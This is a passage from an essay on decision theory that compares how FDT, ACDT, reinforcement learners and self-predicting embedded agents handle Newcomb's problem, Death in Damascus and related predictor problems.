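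MacAskill's remaining objection is that there may be no fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where ours shows none. The two calculators compute different things if the sign means what it does here, but the same thing if it means the opposite. He thinks only our interpretation settles which. If any interpretation is allowed, the algorithm might also match some part of the US economy, so that imagining a different choice would mean imagining a different economy.

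According to Armstrong, the calculators match under a relabelling that flips the sign, and that match is all an agent needs. He excludes the economy because nobody has proposed a mapping to it that an agent could use.

### From matching to dependence

If one looks only at what people actually do, relabelling is flexible enough that the gene passes too. Translating "takes both boxes" as "has the gene" and "takes one box" as "lacks the gene" gives a mapping that holds for 99.9% of people. Armstrong excludes the gene by requiring that it change with the decision. This looks circular, because the search was supposed to determine whether something changes with the decision.

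The reasoning isn't fully circular, because a mapping has to hold across many inputs. A simulator can also predict what the agent would do with different prizes or with three boxes, whereas the gene's prediction stays the same when the problem changes. An agent can check for this difference without first assuming that anything depends on its choice.

Passing the simulator's tests, however many there are, shows only that two processes agree. The third step also assumes that if the agent's function had returned something else, the other process would have too. Armstrong concedes that, once the agent has found a mapping, it acts as though it could set both processes at once. FDT's defenders wanted a theory of logical counterfactuals to justify that assumption, whereas Armstrong stipulates it. So the search gives good evidence about which predictors are worth treating this way, but a causalist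 can accept every mapping it finds and still reject the third step.

Pragmatic FDT can tell Death from Average Death if the agent considers the right mappings. One mapping links Death's guess to the agent's act, including the result of any random draw. Another links Average Death's probabilities to the agent's and leaves the draws independent. Tests with a coin would show which one holds. But the four steps don't include this distinction. An agent that considered only mappings between definite acts would mistake Average Death for Death whenever its own choice was certain.

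### Learning where the arrows go

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) says that CDT and EDT agents both misrepresent the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. Causalists would dispute this. One response to the alleged problem is to let the agent discover the structure for itself, which Armstrong had already tried in *ACDT* ("(a)causal decision theory").

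Like a CDT agent, an ACDT agent deletes the arrows that lead into its decision. It then considers adding arrows from its decision to every other node, including events in the past. It compares the resulting graphs with its experience, keeps the most accurate one and chooses as a CDT agent would. It doesn't interpret the new arrows. If it has played Newcomb's problem several times and tried both options, it will find that the graph with an arrow from decision to prediction fits best, and it will take one box.

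This gives the right answer about the gene if the agent learns from its own history. Its gene never changes, so the prediction stays the same however the agent chooses, and the agent adds no arrow from its choice to the prediction. If it learns from other people, the gene and the simulator produce the same data. Armstrong says that ACDT doesn't assume from the start that similar agents are evidence about each other, and has to learn when they are.

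Even the agent's own history can mislead it. Suppose its mood varies from day to day without its noticing, a cheerful mood inclines it towards one box, and the predictor goes by mood alone. Its choices will then tend to match the predictions. Since the agent has deleted the arrows into its decision, it can represent an unexplained correlation only with an arrow out of that decision, so it will conclude that its choice influences the prediction. To avoid this mistake, it needs to make some choices independently of its mood.

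Armstrong tests ACDT on a blackmail case. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Given that she has the letter, paying is excellent evidence that there are no termites, so EDT recommends paying, even though paying doesn't remove termites. Armstrong expects an ACDT agent to learn, after enough such cases, that its decision affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites.

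The agent will learn that paying doesn't affect termites only if its records include the rounds without letters. Suppose there are termites in 10 rounds out of 100. An owner who always pays gets letters in the 90 rounds without termites, while one who never pays gets letters in the 10 rounds with them. If the agent studies only the rounds with letters, paying seems to prevent termites every time. Over all 100 rounds, there are 10 infestations whether the owner pays or not.

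A distribution predictor creates a similar problem. Suppose the agent takes one box with 90% probability in half the weeks and 10% in the other half. Over all the weeks, the guess matches the act 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), which suggests an arrow from the act to the guess. Within any one week the act and the guess are independent, so the guess must depend on the agent's probabilities. With an outcome predictor, the guess would match the act within each week as well. An ACDT agent can therefore tell the predictors apart if its graph has separate nodes for its probabilities and its act, but the graph Armstrong draws for Newcomb's problem has only one decision node. He does suggest drawing the arrows from the agent's policy or code, but for a different problem, in which a predictor rewards people for what they would have done had a coin landed the other way.

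The man in Damascus can't use any of this, because he chooses only once. Armstrong suggests giving the agent suitable prior beliefs, for instance by asking what evidence would convince us that an accurate predictor existed. That is sensible, but those beliefs have to specify which correlations follow the choice.

### What a learner settles on

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical analysis of agents that have no theory about the predictor and just repeat whatever has brought high rewards. Reinforcement learning is a branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. It usually assumes that the environment responds only to what the learner does. Bell and colleagues let the environment respond directly to the learner's *policy* as well, which here means its choice probabilities. In their example,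 drivers who know that self-driving cars are cautious cut in front of them more often, even when a particular car happens to be driving aggressively.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 with a probability equal to the learner's probability of taking one box, and the other box holds 5. This is a distribution predictor. If *x* is the probability of taking one box, then

One box: 10*x*

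Both boxes: 10*x* + 5

Whole policy: 5 + 5*x*

The best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10, although taking both always pays 5 more for any given policy.

The learners keep a running estimate of the reward from each act. They mostly choose the act with the highest estimate and sometimes try the others. Suppose such a learner's policy settles, its estimates become accurate, and it eventually stops choosing acts it rates as inferior. Bell and colleagues prove that every act it still uses must then be the best available given that policy, a property they call *strong ratifiability*. This property matches the equilibrium in equilibrium CDT because it takes the agent's policy as given, rather than its act as Jeffrey's condition does. In their Newcomb problem, a learner that keeps experimenting can settle only on taking both boxes, for a reward of 5.

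The learner has no model of causation. It favours two boxes because the action it samples in any one round doesn't affect the predictor's guess, so rounds in which it took both boxes always look better than rounds in which it took one. The missing term would appear only if the learner compared rounds in which its policy was different.

The loss can be large. In another of their examples, one act is always worth 1 more than the other, but the reward for either act is reduced by 100(*x* − ½)², where *x* is the probability of the better act. The best policy is *x* = 0.505, with an average reward of about 0.50. The learner can only settle on *x* = 1, where it gets −24.

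Experimenting less can help a learner keep taking one box. If it never tries two boxes again, it may keep a low estimate for that option, formed when the predictor expected it to take both. Another try would earn 15, which would raise the estimate and start to draw the learner away from taking one box.

In their version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth 10, the journey is free and Death is a distribution predictor. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy. The full slope explains this coincidence. If *x* and *y* are the probabilities that the agent and Death go to Aleppo, then

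U(*x*, *y*) = 10*x*(1 − *y*) + 10(1 − *x*)*y*

Swapping *x* and *y* doesn't change the payoff, so the payoff responds equally to both when they are equal. The missing term therefore equals the causal slope, and both are zero at the same point. In the earlier variant with prizes of 1,000 and 200, swapping *x* and *y* does change the payoff, so a learner could settle only on the same poor policy as equilibrium CDT.

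### When the learner doesn't settle

Every environment of this kind that responds continuously to the learner's probabilities has a strongly ratifiable policy, but the learner may never reach it. Some learners choose the act with the highest estimated value except on rare, random occasions. In Death in Damascus, such a learner can't settle, because it would have to give the two cities equal probability and it never does. While it mostly chooses Aleppo, its occasional visits to Damascus go well, so it switches to Damascus, and then the same thing happens in reverse.

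A *softmax* learner changes its probabilities gradually as its estimates change, and experiments less over time. Bell and colleagues tested it on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The only strongly ratifiable policy, which is again the best one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. In simulations, the learner reliably converged to this policy if it reduced its experimentation slowly enough.

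But they construct a problem with three acts in which a softmax learner almost surely never settles. The only strongly ratifiable policy gives the acts equal probability, and whenever the learner is close to that policy, its experience pushes it away. They suspect the same of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the learner's own probabilities, with payoffs of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. They have not proved this, but in their simulations learners kept moving from one favourite act to the next.

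None of this arises if the predictor foresees the act itself. Bell and colleagues point out in a footnote that the problem is then an ordinary one, in which rewards depend only on what the learner does. Against an accurate outcome predictor, the learner comes to take one box in Newcomb's problem. It also comes to stay in Damascus if the journey lowers its payoff at all, assuming it can survive long enough to learn this. Without being told which kind of predictor it faces, the learner therefore ends up with EDT's answer against outcome predictors and equilibrium CDT's answer against distribution predictors. Bell and colleagues also mention learners that assign values to whole policies. Of the policies they consider, these learners end up with the one that has the highest expected payoff given that the agent follows it, so they can include the missing term.

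Some environments respond to what the learner would have done in other circumstances. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that simulates how the learner would have acted if all its past rewards had been zero. The environment gives a reward of 1 if the learner's actual choice matches the simulated one and −1 if not, so it rewards the learner for ignoring rewards. A learner that only records which acts earned high rewards won't discover this rule. It has to consider how it would have behaved with a different history, which is also what a mapping between whole functions describes.

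### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies learning agents that predict their own acts along with everything else. Each of an agent's hypotheses, called a *universe*, specifies both how the agent behaves and how its surroundings respond. The agent updates on its own acts as well as on what it observes, so an act can be evidence about other agents.

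In the repeated games they analyse, the players in any one universe choose independently, given what has happened so far. The correlation comes from the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in. For example, in the prisoner's dilemma with Spohn's payoffs, there might be two equally likely universes, one where each player cooperates with probability 0.9 and one where each cooperates with probability 0.1. If the agent cooperates, it should think the other player will cooperate with probability 0.82. If it defects, that probability falls to 0.18. Cooperating is then worth 1.64 and defecting 1.36, so the agent cooperates.

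This cooperation doesn't last. After one round of mutual cooperation, the agent is almost sure it is in the cooperative universe. It now puts the probability that the other player cooperates at about 0.90 if the agent itself cooperates and 0.82 if it defects, so cooperating is worth 1.80 and defecting 2.64. Its act is no longer useful evidence, as in Eells's defence of EDT when an agent comes to know itself.

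When the other player is an exact copy of the agent, the correlation can persist. The agent considers universes in which both players' acts are fixed in advance and always match. It can't tell from past rounds which of these universes it is in, because universes with the same past rounds may still differ in the next one. Its next act is therefore decisive evidence of the copy's next act. An outcome predictor is like the copy, since each possible result of the draw corresponds to a universe in which the guess already matches. A distribution predictor is like the player with a fixed tendency. The framework can therefore represent both predictors, and the agent can learn which it faces.

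The agent described by Meulemans and colleagues doesn't separate the simulator from the gene as FDT requires. They list shared genes alongside a shared base model (the trained system from which several AIs derive) as ordinary sources of similarity, and their agent treats any such similarity as evidence. They chose EDT partly because it allows forms of cooperation that CDT excludes and because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities. They set FDT aside because they considered it hard to formalise for a sequence of decisions. Their agent also evaluates one act at a time, so it would miss the optimum against Average Death, as other evidentialists do.

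Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions become accurate if it gave the true universe some probability at the start, but the proof covers only predictions about what actually happens. An agent that always cooperates with its copy never sees what the copy would have done if the agent had defected, so its belief about that can remain wrong forever.
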